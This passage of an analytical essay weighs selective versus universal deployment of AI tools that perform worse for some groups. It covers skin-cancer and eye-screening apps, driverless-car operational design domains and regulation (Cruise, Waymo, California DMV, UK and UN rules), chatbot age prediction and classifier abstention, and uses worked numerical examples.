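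Vandersluis and Savulescu also ask what else a supporter of delay would have to accept. If no group should benefit before another, women should have waited for the breast cancer tool until it worked for men. A critic might answer that delay is required only when the excluded group has suffered historic injustice, which men have not. But men of African descent have, and they are more likely than white men to get breast cancer, so women would still have to wait. The critic could then argue that women may go first because they are worse off than men on average, while light-skinned patients may not because they are better off on average than dark-skinned patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that the worse-off group should have priority in both cases, and ask how much priority it should have.

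They answer with the British philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, which holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to worse-off people. They argue that the benefit to light-skinned patients could be large enough because melanoma is so much more common in light skin, and that the way to give dark-skinned patients priority is through better human care.

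Parfit's view rules out a delay that doesn't benefit the excluded group. If they would get a working app on the same date either way, delay gives them no benefit to give extra weight to. Someone could still prefer delay because they think inequality is bad in itself, or because they think an app for light skin does separate harm by confirming to Black patients that medicine serves other people first.

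The case for delay is much stronger if it makes the developer finish a version for everyone sooner. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that permission to sell a "majority" version may reduce the incentive to build one for everyone, and that a company might offer only a vague promise about the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 new patients a year, a tool for group A finds 900 more cases a year than doctors alone. Suppose a version for group B would find 100 more, and a company already selling to group A would take five years to build it. If the regulator instead made everyone wait for a version that works for both groups, the company would finish sooner.

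| Wait for everyone | Diagnoses A loses | Diagnoses B gains | Weight on B's diagnoses at which delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 450 | 450 | 1 |
| 1 year | 900 | 400 | 2.25 |
| 2 years | 1,800 | 300 | 6 |

With a six-month wait, the benefits of delay equal its harms even if a diagnosis counts the same in both groups. With a two-year wait, a diagnosis in group B would have to count as much as six in group A for them to be equal. If the regulator can hold the company to the same date while group A already has the tool, delay gains nothing for group B. The argument for selective deployment therefore depends on the company promising a dated plan, enforced by a penalty.

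### Data that Google could have paid for

Vandersluis and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that spending money could not have quickly produced the missing skin data, but they seem to doubt it. They point out that Google was a $1.5 trillion company while the Cambridge researchers had a tiny budget, and that DermAssist does not appear to need government help to reach excluded groups.

Their own figures support the doubt. The United States has 300,000 new breast cancers a year and 100 female patients for every male one, so about 3,000 of the patients are men. It has 100,000 new melanomas a year and 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one, so about 3,200 are dark-skinned. The two excluded groups are about equally rare, but a breast cancer prognosis takes years to confirm, while a skin diagnosis needs a photograph and a biopsy result. About 140 melanomas in dark-skinned patients,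 or some 4% of a year's American cases in that group, would be enough to measure a miss rate of around 10% to within 5 percentage points. Collecting them would involve many hospitals, though, and training a better model would take more cases.

Melanoma was also only one of the app's 26 conditions. Conditions such as acne and eczema are common at every skin tone, so the rarity of melanoma cannot explain why 0.3% of the training samples came from people with the darkest skin type. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that common diseases such as diabetes need a separate analysis, and a general skin app mostly assesses common conditions.

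So their replies succeed for the Cambridge tool but are much weaker for DermAssist. If Google could have collected the data within months, a regulator would have had good reason to require it to do so before release. The levelling-down objection still has some force, because a light-skinned person with an undetected melanoma is not to blame for Google's choices. But how much that person would lose without the app is uncertain, since Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that nobody has proved its benefit even for light skin. A regulator also has to consider that the next developer will see whether leaving people out saved Google money.

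A less harmful way to keep up the pressure on the developer is to let the approval expire, as NICE's permission for DERM does after three years. If a selective approval ended unless the developer met its targets for the excluded group, the developer would stand to lose money, and nobody would have to wait at the start.

Selective release can also help the people it leaves out. Goetz and colleagues argue that putting an AI system into a clinic is slow but updating it later is fairly easy. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that excluded patients could be "fast followers", who get the system after others have found its faults. That would help with faults such as software crashes or confusing instructions, but a trial on patients with light skin will not reveal how the model fails on patients with dark skin.

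### When a weaker tool is better than none

The strongest reason to release a tool to everyone is that the people it serves worst may still want it. A person with dark skin who cannot see a dermatologist this year might sensibly choose an app that catches 60% of melanomas over no check at all. A developer who withholds the app takes that choice away, supposedly for the person's own good.

The danger is that the app falsely reassures people who have cancer. Suppose 40 of 100 dark-skinned people with melanoma would see a doctor without the app. If the app flags 60 of the 100 and everyone follows its advice, 60 people go instead of 40, though about 16 of the original 40 now stay home. If 80 would have gone without the app, the number falls from 80 to 60. When people rely on the app completely, it helps a group only if the share of cancers it flags is larger than the share of people who would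 have gone anyway.

Giving users accurate error rates could change this. If users know that the app misses four melanomas in ten, and those who were going to see a doctor still go, the number of melanomas seen by a doctor rises from 40 to 76 in one version and from 80 to 92 in the other, and no cancer goes unseen because of the app. Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves raise the option of giving underrepresented groups the tool along with the error rates for those groups, if the tool is accurate enough to be useful and the rates are reliable.

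DermAssist's published validation data included only one sample of the darkest skin, which is too few for a reliable miss rate because the result could only be 0% or 100%. Many other skin apps have no better evidence. According to Dermatology Times, a European review found evidence in PubMed, the main database of medical research, for only 20% of the skin apps it examined.

People may not act on the figures either. In *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (2025), users of one app relied heavily on matching their skin to its example pictures. If the pictures mostly show light skin, a dark-skinned user may still trust a bad match despite a printed miss rate. A developer relying on informed choice would have to test whether the warning changes what people do.

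The argument for releasing a weaker tool is most persuasive where care is scarce. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that almost half of Indigenous Australians do not get eye screening as often as national guidelines recommend. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents loss of sight. Even a tool that missed a fifth of cases would find the other four-fifths among people who would otherwise go unscreened.

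People whose disease is detected may still go untreated. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes AI screening of 827 people in Rwanda that detected 92% of cases, but only 53.4% of the people referred went to their appointment. If people with and without the disease attended equally often, about 49 of every 100 people with it reached a specialist. Detecting every case would have raised that number to 53, while raising attendance to 60% with the same tool would have raised it to 55. Delaying such a programme until its error rates were equal would be a poor use of time.

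Savulescu has also argued for release to everyone where everyone gains. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an eye-screening tool from Singapore that detects 100% of referable cases in Chinese patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 97.1% in Malay patients. The paper concludes that a biased tool is permissible if introducing it reduces the influence of existing biases, or if its benefits are large and every group shares in them, even unevenly.

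The existing disparity in referrals in Singapore is far larger than the tool's disparity. Malays are at least 20% of the country's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those clinicians refer to specialists for retinopathy. Possible reasons include lost pay, language, distrust and prejudice among doctors. If the tool were perfect for Malay patients, it would find about 3% more of their cases, whereas their share of referrals would have to nearly triple to reach 20%. Delaying release to improve the tool for Malay patients would leave the referral gap as it is.

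It is less clear that Malay patients would gain from the tool. Muyskens and colleagues say that it improves detection for every group, but also that it is about as sensitive as human graders. If it is no more sensitive than they are, most of the gain would have to come from faster screening, and a health service would need to check that Malay patients get their share of the extra capacity.

### Making one group worse off to help another

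Vandersluis and Savulescu reject release to everyone when it would harm dark-skinned patients, because it would treat them as "collateral damage". Parfit's priority view does not support such a firm rule. In the earlier example of risk transfer, release to everyone finds 900 more cases in group A and 100 fewer in group B. Even if each diagnosis in group B counted as much as five in group A, the priority view would still favour release, by 900 to 500. Their position therefore rests on two principles, that benefits can be weighed against each other when choosing between delay and selective deployment, and that larger benefits to others cannot justify harming a group.

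Someone who cares only about outcomes will find this inconsistent, since a missed cancer is equally bad whether the app or a delay caused it. The usual defence is that depriving a patient of a diagnosis they would otherwise have had is worse than failing to provide a new one. Most medical ethics accepts some version of this distinction. For example, a doctor may not harm one patient to save two others. The rule also allows unequal gains. *Building a Healthier Future* (2025), from the American civil rights organisation the NAACP, calls for ensuring that AI does not worsen health outcomes, and a tool that helps some groups more than others can meet that standard.

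Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, are more flexible. They argue that governments have a duty not to restrict useful medical AI without good reason, so a delay needs justifying too. They accept slight reductions in the quality of care when many more people get care as a result. But they say a greater overall benefit is not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer the most injustice. In that case, whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the size of the harm, how unequal care already is, whether patients can get care without AI, and whether the disadvantaged group loses or only gains less than others.

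These papers are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than the number of papers suggests. Savulescu and Muyskens also co-wrote the right-to-health article. Vandersluis and Mihaela van der Schaar, who helped to build the Cambridge tool, both co-wrote the paper by Goetz and colleagues.

All of them discuss patients, who can usually refuse a tool and may benefit from it. The case for a firm rule against harm is stronger when the person at risk is a bystander, such as a child near a driverless car, who can neither refuse the risk nor be left out of the deployment. If only passengers benefit, the deployment also fails the test that Muyskens and colleagues propose, which is that every group should share in the benefits.

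The best reply is that people often accept risks from strangers. A speeding ambulance endangers pedestrians who are not ill, yet most of them would agree to the practice because they may need an ambulance one day. The risk from driverless cars could be justified in the same way if children also rode in them, or if the cars made the streets safer for children on the whole. But the first condition fails for families who never use the service, and if the second holds, children are not worse off than at baseline. A company that relies on this reply should be able to show that the group bearing the extra risk also gets enough of the benefit.

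### Doubts about the benefit and the fallback

Selective deployment rests on the assumptions that the tool helps the people who get it and that everyone else's care stays the same. Critics have questioned both.

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, reply to Goetz and colleagues that good test results for a group do not show that a model will improve that group's health. A developer's own tests are the most favourable conditions a model will meet. Gallifant and colleagues are particularly concerned when a model fails some patients even in those tests, partly because it may be relying on misleading patterns that will also make it fail the majority in an ordinary clinic.

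They recommend a period of silent evaluation, in which the model runs in the background on real patients and doctors do not see its output. For a skin tool, the team could compare the model's answers for each group with the doctors' answers and with later biopsies. This delays release, but it gives the hospital the comparison with baseline it needs to choose. Silent evaluation suits diagnosis better than prognosis, where outcomes take years to learn. It also cannot show whether doctors will make better decisions once they see the model's output, so monitoring has to continue after release.

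Gallifant and colleagues also distinguish between biological reasons for unequal performance, such as differences between the sexes, and social ones. Goetz and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn that exclusion on social grounds may continue past injustice. Skin tone involves both kinds of reason, because pigment changes how a lesion looks in a photograph, but the shortage of photographs has largely social causes.

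Releasing an AI system for only some patients may gradually worsen care for the patients it isn't used on. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, argues that small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, will still depend on human experts, and that this expertise may decline as AI takes over the common cases. Natali et al. (2025) review a wider concern that AI is eroding doctors' skills. If a hospital's doctors read half as many scans as before, they may become worse at reading the scans of patients the AI cannot handle.

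The effect could also be the opposite, since a tool that handles most patients leaves specialists more time for the rest. A hospital can find out which occurs by tracking the excluded group's waiting times and missed diagnoses, starting before the release. Vandersluis and Savulescu's argument depends on excluded patients' care staying the same, so a clear decline would remove the justification for leaving them out.

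### The facts on which the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the facts. The most important is whether the group does worse with the tool than at baseline. If the group gains, even by less than others, Savulescu and his co-authors favour release to everyone, and the main argument for delay is that it creates pressure to improve the tool. If the group loses, they would keep the tool away from it, which is possible only where staff or software can identify its members. How much exclusion would harm those people depends on the quality of other care, and a delay would harm everyone else more the longer it lasted.

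| Case | Worse off with the system than at baseline? | Can the group be kept out? | Other care | Likely wait for a fix | Option the facts favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge tool, men | Possibly | Yes | Usual cancer care | Years | Release for women |
| DermAssist, darkest skin | Unknown | Unreliably | Dermatologists, often after a long wait | Perhaps months, if Google pays | A short delay to collect data |
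| Singapore eye screening, Malay patients | Probably not | Yes | Human graders | Unknown | Release to everyone, with checks on referrals |
| Driverless cars, children | Unknown | No | Does not apply | Unknown | Restriction or delay until the operator has figures for children |

The hardest case is a tool that helps most patients a great deal, harms a group that nobody can reliably identify, and would take years to repair. Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay it, and someone who counts only total harm would release it. More data would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether a large benefit can justify the harm. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that technical measurements cannot settle which errors are tolerable, and that health systems should publicly report who benefits and who bears the errors. A hospital facing this choice should at least publish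 the expected losses for the harmed group and ask its members before deciding, even if it cannot predict which individuals will be harmed.

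## Restricting a system by place, time and conditions

The operator of a driverless car can keep it away from the streets, hours and weather in which a known failure does the most harm, even though the operator cannot choose which pedestrians the car meets. This is a compromise between releasing the car everywhere and holding it back. It works only if the car's software can detect those conditions in advance, which is very hard for some failures.

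### How an operational design domain works

A developer writes an operational design domain as a list of conditions. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car industry standards body, contrasts a low-speed shuttle that might run on fixed city routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that might work only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) is the international standard for writing these lists, and regulators can use it to judge whether a service suits their region.

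Each restriction has to be something the software can check. For example, software can compare "less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour" with a measurement, but "light rain" is too vague.

According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the listed conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show this may need to add restrictions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) stresses the need for detection, because nothing prompts a car to stop or hand over control if it doesn't detect that it has left its domain.

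Place and time are the easiest conditions to check, because the car only has to compare its position with a geofence and the hour with a timetable. For other conditions, EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* lists signals a car can use, including weather data, the quality of lane markings, and sensor diagnostics.

A car with a person in the driver's seat can alert that person to take over, but a robotaxi has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for autonomous vehicles, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require companies to describe in advance what their cars will do. A car might hand control to a remote driver, move clear of traffic, or continue to a safer place to stop.

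Stopping can cause trouble too. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked the streets and the company had to suspend service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but dozens can hold up an ambulance, so an operator should test what happens when the whole fleet leaves its domain at the same moment.

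### Turning a failure into a boundary

Suppose a car misses too many pedestrians in fog. The car can estimate visibility from how far away its sensors pick up road signs whose positions it knows. At 45 miles an hour, a car that takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop, so it should not drive at that speed when visibility is less than that distance.

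The car also needs time to get off the road. If fog can cut visibility from 150 metres to 60 in three minutes, and the car needs three minutes to reach a safe stopping place, it has to start leaving while visibility is still 150 metres, which gives it a margin of 90 metres.

The operator then has to test whether the cars keep to their restrictions, as well as how they drive. If the software recognises fog 95% of the time and the fleet meets fog 200 times a year, cars will carry on into it about ten times a year. The operator also has to repeat the test after each software update. Cruise did not allow its cars to make unprotected left turns, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. According to internal materials that The Intercept reviewed, some cars began making these turns after a botched update.

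Requiring a car to slow down near children is a poor restriction when its detector misses some children, because the rule relies on that detector. If the detector misses 40% of children, the car will not slow down for those 40%, who need it most. The rule is still worth having for the other 60%.

A rule such as "no driving in school zones from 7:30 to 9:00 and from 2:30 to 4:00 on school days" works even if the car cannot detect children at all, because the software needs only a map, a clock and the school calendar to follow it. The operator has to leave enough time for trips to finish before the restriction starts. If a trip through the zone could take 35 minutes in bad traffic, the operator has to stop accepting such trips at 1:55.

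| Known failure | Boundary that relies on the failing part | Boundary the car can check | What the second boundary leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses children | Near children | School zones at set hours | Parks, home streets, weekends, holidays |
| Misses pedestrians in the dark | Where pedestrians are hard to see | Half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise | Tunnels, very dark storms |
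| Drives into freeway roadworks | Near roadworks | All freeways | Roadworks on city streets |

An operator can schedule some restrictions from a calendar. Cruise's staff noted that they lacked data on children in costumes, and an operator with the same problem could keep its cars off residential streets on Halloween evening. But a calendar will not show that a school has closed early because of snow. In principle, the school could alert companies the way local emergency officials in California can. These officials can send a company a temporary geofence, and the company must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

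### What a school-hours rule gains and costs

In an invented example, human drivers would injure 100 adults and 20 children over some period, while a driverless fleet making the same trips would injure 60 adults and 24 children. In both cases, 20% of the adult injuries and 60% of the child injuries would happen during school hours.

If the operator keeps the fleet off the road during school hours, human drivers make those trips and injure 20 adults and 12 children. The fleet drives the rest of the time and injures 48 adults and 9.6 children. The table also shows two milder restrictions.

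| | Adults injured | Children injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Fleet at all hours | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Fleet off the road in school hours | 68 | 21.6 | 89.6 |
| Fleet off the streets around schools in school hours | 62 | 22.4 | 84.4 |
| Fleet at all hours, but slower in school hours | 56.4 | 19.7 | 76.1 |

Taking the fleet off the road during school hours prevents 2.4 child injuries compared with unrestricted service, but causes 8 more adult injuries, or 3.3 for each child injury prevented. Someone who counts only total harm would reject this restriction. It would also be unacceptable to anyone who opposes shifting any risk from one group to another, because 1.6 more children are still injured than with human drivers.

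This fleet injures 20% more children than human drivers do at every hour, so keeping it off the road for only part of the day cannot bring child injuries down to the human level. But suppose all four extra injuries happened in school hours, so that the fleet injured 16 children then and 8 at other times. Leaving school hours to human drivers would then reduce child injuries to 20, the same as if humans drove all day. An operator should therefore find out when the extra injuries happen before choosing which hours to restrict.

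A smaller restriction can offer a better trade-off between adult and child injuries. The fourth row is based on the assumption that the streets around schools, in school hours, account for 5% of adult injuries and 40% of child injuries. Closing only those streets to the fleet at those times leads to 1.25 more adult injuries for each child injury prevented.

Slowing the cars down may be better still. In the earlier example of a child who steps out 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour that detected the child one second late hit them at about 21. At 20 miles an hour, the same car with the same delay would stop about 5 metres short of the child. The last row of the table uses a guess that lower speeds would prevent 30% of the fleet's injuries in school hours, which would leave both groups better off than under any other option in the table. A lower speed cannot prevent a collision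 with a child the car never detects, but it makes the injuries less severe.

The calculation also assumes that human drivers take over every cancelled trip. The restriction looks better if some riders walk, take the bus or stay at home instead, without causing injuries. Adult injuries stay below 60 if human drivers take over fewer than 60% of the cancelled trips.

On the other hand, human drivers may be especially dangerous near schools. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in a school zone. An operator should measure how safely people drive on those streets at those hours instead of using a city-wide average.

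A real operator with these counts would not be sure that its fleet was worse for children, because a count of 24 injuries is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 15 to 36. The operator would have to base the case for a restriction mostly on detection tests and staged encounters with dummies.

### Cruise and children

Internal documents that The Intercept described in November 2023 show that Cruise restricted its service partly to protect children, a reason it did not give the public.

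Cruise's safety staff worried that its cars might drive too fast at crosswalks, or near a child who could run into the street. They lacked data on children who suddenly leave an adult's side, fall over or ride bicycles. After simulating a drive near a small child, they could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit the child. In another test, a car travelling at 28 miles an hour hit a dummy the size of a toddler with its side mirror, even though it had detected the dummy.

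The dummy test weakens Cruise's later defence that its software detected children and only failed to classify them as children, because the software detected the dummy and the collision still happened. This was only one test, but engineers were also struggling to fix the software. In simulations, it missed children more often after they had tried to improve it.

Cruise aimed to be as safe around children as an average Uber driver, but its own documents noted that it was not meeting this target. By the company's own estimate at the time, children were therefore at more risk from its cars than from an average Uber driver, in addition to the disparity between children and adults. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told The Intercept that management's apparent response to a memo saying this was to "keep going".

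Cruise replied that its cars had beaten a human benchmark in simulated and closed-course tests of critical situations involving children. Both claims could be true, because a computer may brake faster than a person once a child is in its path but still end up in that situation more often because it does not slow down beforehand.

The company also pointed out that its cars had never hit a child on the road. That is weak evidence, because its fleet had driven only a small fraction of the 300 million miles in which it expected one such collision. Five million miles without a collision, for example, would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles. The company must therefore have extrapolated its estimate of one collision per 300 million miles from other events, such as near misses.

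In August 2023, Cruise announced cuts to its daytime service in San Francisco but did not mention children. According to a safety memo, the cuts effectively reduced the overall risk, though they did not solve the technical problem.

The DMV worked with Cruise that month on a voluntary 50% cut to its fleet because Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Halving the fleet suits a problem with blocked streets better than a risk to children. In the worked example, halving it during school hours would still leave 22.8 children injured, compared with 20 with human drivers. A regulator who knew about the risk to children might have asked for a larger cut.

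Cruise told The Intercept it was inaccurate to say that its cars did not detect children or take appropriate care around them. But it conceded that in simulations that summer, its cars had sometimes temporarily lost track of children at the roadside. Cruise said it had fixed the problem but did not say how long it had lasted or what the company had changed.

Cruise's robotaxi service ended for reasons unrelated to children. On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, mainly because Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in late 2024 and now uses the technology in a driver-assistance system.

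Nobody outside the company ever established whether the daytime cut had protected children, and the data to do so may not have existed. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reported that NHTSA did not know the number of relevant pedestrian incidents when it opened an investigation that October. A count of collisions also leaves out near misses, such as one in a video from the time that shows a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing.

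### California's permits and the freeway ban

A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially in California must declare the cars' operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. It must list the conditions the cars cannot handle, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and tell local authorities which roads it will use, on which days and at what times. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

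The company has to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Waymo's whole fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours, and a test of that many miles will include few children on bicycles. The mileage rule therefore does little to reveal failures that affect a particular group, so the DMV has to look for them in the safety case.

In 2023 the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to ask Cruise for a voluntary cut. The rules it adopted in April 2026 let it limit a company's fleet, area, road types, hours or operation in certain weather, or require a test driver in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

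The DMV used its new power against Waymo on November 11, 2026. Several of the company's cars had driven into active freeway construction zones on May 18. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed service later in the year. Then three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, these incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

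The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, although the main danger was to workers in construction zones. A ban on entering construction zones would have had the same flaw as a "near children" restriction, since the cars were already failing to respond to the zones. The software can follow a freeway ban because it can find freeways on a map, but Waymo also loses all the freeway trips that would have passed no roadworks. A narrower ban could use the highway authority's list of planned closures, though it would miss emergency closures and crews who start early.

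Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the Highway 101 incident. Its overall safety record is very good. But cones don't protect the workers behind them from a car that drives through, and the DMV did not have to wait for an injury before acting.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). This makes sense if the cars run similar software everywhere, because a fault found in California could then cause failures in other states. But in late 2025, Waymo had declined the Austin school district's request to keep its cars away from schools during the hours when school buses load and unload.

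California's Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi services. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service, although San Francisco's safety and traffic agencies wanted a slower approach. Within days, Cruise's cars caused the disruption that led the DMV to seek a smaller fleet. A company that discovers its system fails for a particular group should tell both regulators, since either may be about to decide on its hours or its fleet.

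### The British draft and the international rules

The UK government's *Automated vehicles*, published for consultation in June 2026, contains ten draft principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use British roads. The minimum standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which the government considers higher than that of an average driver. One principle limits vehicles to the conditions their makers designed them for. Another is that vehicles should interact safely with all road users, including those most at risk, such as children, older adults and disabled people.

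The draft also says that vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government's explanation is stricter: better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The fleet in the worked example would fail this stricter test even with the school-hours restriction, which leaves child injuries 8% above the human level. A minister applying the draft principle, however, could decide that 8% was not disproportionate. The government should make clear in the final text which standard it means.

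The government rejected a numerical safety target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and wants to judge how the vehicles behave instead. This approach works well for restrictions, because an examiner can check on a track whether a car slows down at the edge of a school zone. But a car can behave well around every child it detects and still fail to detect many others, so the examiner also needs its detection results.

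A draft United Nations regulation would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It would also require developers to have a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already tie approval to a stated operational design domain.

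UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, and allows them only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. This protects children on foot without relying on the car to recognise them, because they are not supposed to be there. A robotaxi company could not apply the same restriction in a city without giving up most of its business.

### Districts without service, and restrictions that never end

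A geofence can also keep the cars out of the places where they would do the most good. In San Francisco, 12% of the streets account for more than 68% of severe and fatal injuries. Suppose a fleet would prevent 40% of the severe injuries on every street where it replaced human drivers. If the operator kept it off the dangerous 12%, the citywide reduction would fall from 40% to about 13%. A street's danger is a good reason to restrict the cars only if they do worse there than human drivers.

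People who live in an excluded area lose the service, and some may have few other ways to travel, but they at least avoid the risk. They are worse off if the company refuses to pick up passengers in their district but still sends its cars through it. A city that approves a geofence should ask for one map of where the cars will stop for passengers and another of where they will drive.

Some restrictions may last for years because nobody has much reason to lift them. Freeway trips are valuable to Waymo, so it has a strong incentive to satisfy the DMV. But access to a few streets around schools for three hours a day may be worth so little that the operator never pays for the better detector. Paperwork also discourages operators from lifting restrictions. Inside Global Tech points out that in California, even changing the days of operation requires a permit modification, with more test miles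 and safety evidence.

California leaves it to the company to ask for a restriction to be lifted and to show that it has dealt with the cause. A company that is content with the restriction can choose not to ask, and its cars will keep failing to detect children in the park on Saturdays. A regulator can prevent this by setting a date for the company to report its detection results for children, and by widening the restriction if those results have not improved.

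## Excluding people, changing the threshold and adding human review

The patients a tool helps and the patients it fails use the same hospital, so limiting where the tool is used can't separate them. The hospital can instead exclude some patients, allow the tool to give no answer in some cases, change the score at which it reports a disease, or have a person check the result. Chatbot companies and police forces have similar options. British police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in their face-matching software because it was misidentifying women and Black people too often, then reversed the decision a month later.

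### Leaving patients out of a device's stated use

Makers of medical devices have to state what a device does and which patients it is for. American regulators call this the indications for use. IDx-DR, for example, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. When the Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018, its indications covered only people with diabetes who were at least 22 and had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

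A label that limits software to adults does not stop anyone from running it on a 15-year-old. American doctors may generally use an authorised device "off-label", on patients its indications leave out. This can be reasonable if the doctor knows the tool's limits and has nothing better. It is more worrying when nobody has decided to do it. If a hospital runs all of its 20,000 chest X-rays a year through a tool built for adults, and 3% of them are of children, the tool will process 600 children's X-rays a year without any doctor having chosen to use it on a child.

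An X-ray file normally includes the patient's date of birth, so the hospital's software can check it and withhold the tool's output for children. A similar check won't work for skin tone, which the file is unlikely to contain, or for an HIV infection that nobody has diagnosed.

An age limit may also be in the wrong place. The adult chest X-ray tool discussed earlier did worse on children under 7 than on older children, so excluding everyone under 18 could deny it to teenagers for whom it works well enough. The developer could run the tool on children's scans without showing clinicians the results, then set the limit at the age below which the error rate starts to rise.

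### Age limits on chatbots

A chatbot company usually has only the user's word for their age. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after several families sued it over harm to their children. OpenAI instead gave teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. In January 2026 it began to predict which accounts belong to under-18s, using signals such as when someone is active and how long the account has existed. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the restricted version, and an adult can reverse a mistake by proving their age.

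Any such prediction involves a threshold. The figures below are invented, for a service with 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adults.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s treated as adults | 10,000 (10%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Adults treated as under-18s | 27,000 (3%) | 135,000 (15%) |

The strict threshold protects 7,000 more teenagers, but more than half of the people it places in the restricted version are adults. Some of these adults will be unable or unwilling to upload an identity document. Others may leave for a competitor, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer the lenient threshold.

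The average also hides differences by age. A 10% miss rate could mean 2% for 13-year-olds and 25% for 17-year-olds, since people just under 18 behave much like people just over it. That would be less alarming than the reverse. A 12-year-old who uses a parent's account may be even harder to detect, because the signals mostly describe the parent. A company should report its miss rate for each year of age.

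With either threshold, thousands of teenagers use the adult version, so the most important protections, such as the response to a user who talks about suicide, have to work there too. A ban can also push teenagers towards a chatbot with fewer protections. For teenagers who would switch, the company's chatbot should be compared with that one rather than with no chatbot.

### Letting the system abstain

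A system that can abstain gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is below a cut-off. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such systems with an ideal one that gives every right answer a higher score than every wrong one. If a model is right 90% of the time, the ideal version could answer 90% of cases without error. Real models fall short, partly because they are confident about some of their mistakes.

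A common remedy is to recalibrate the scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this usually does little for abstention, because it changes the scores without changing their order. A system that withholds the lowest-scoring tenth of cases will still withhold the same ones. Better methods, such as combining several models, can change the order. Recalibrating each group separately can also change it, which would help a group for whom the model's confidence is lower than its accuracy.

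A single cut-off can widen the gap between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports that Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstention could magnify existing differences in accuracy, and even reduce accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results. An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without abstention | 900 | 700 |
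| Cases the system passes to a doctor | 200 | 400 |
| Right answers among the cases it keeps | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 390 of 600 (65%) |
| Right overall, if the doctor gets 80% of the passed cases right | 940 | 710 |
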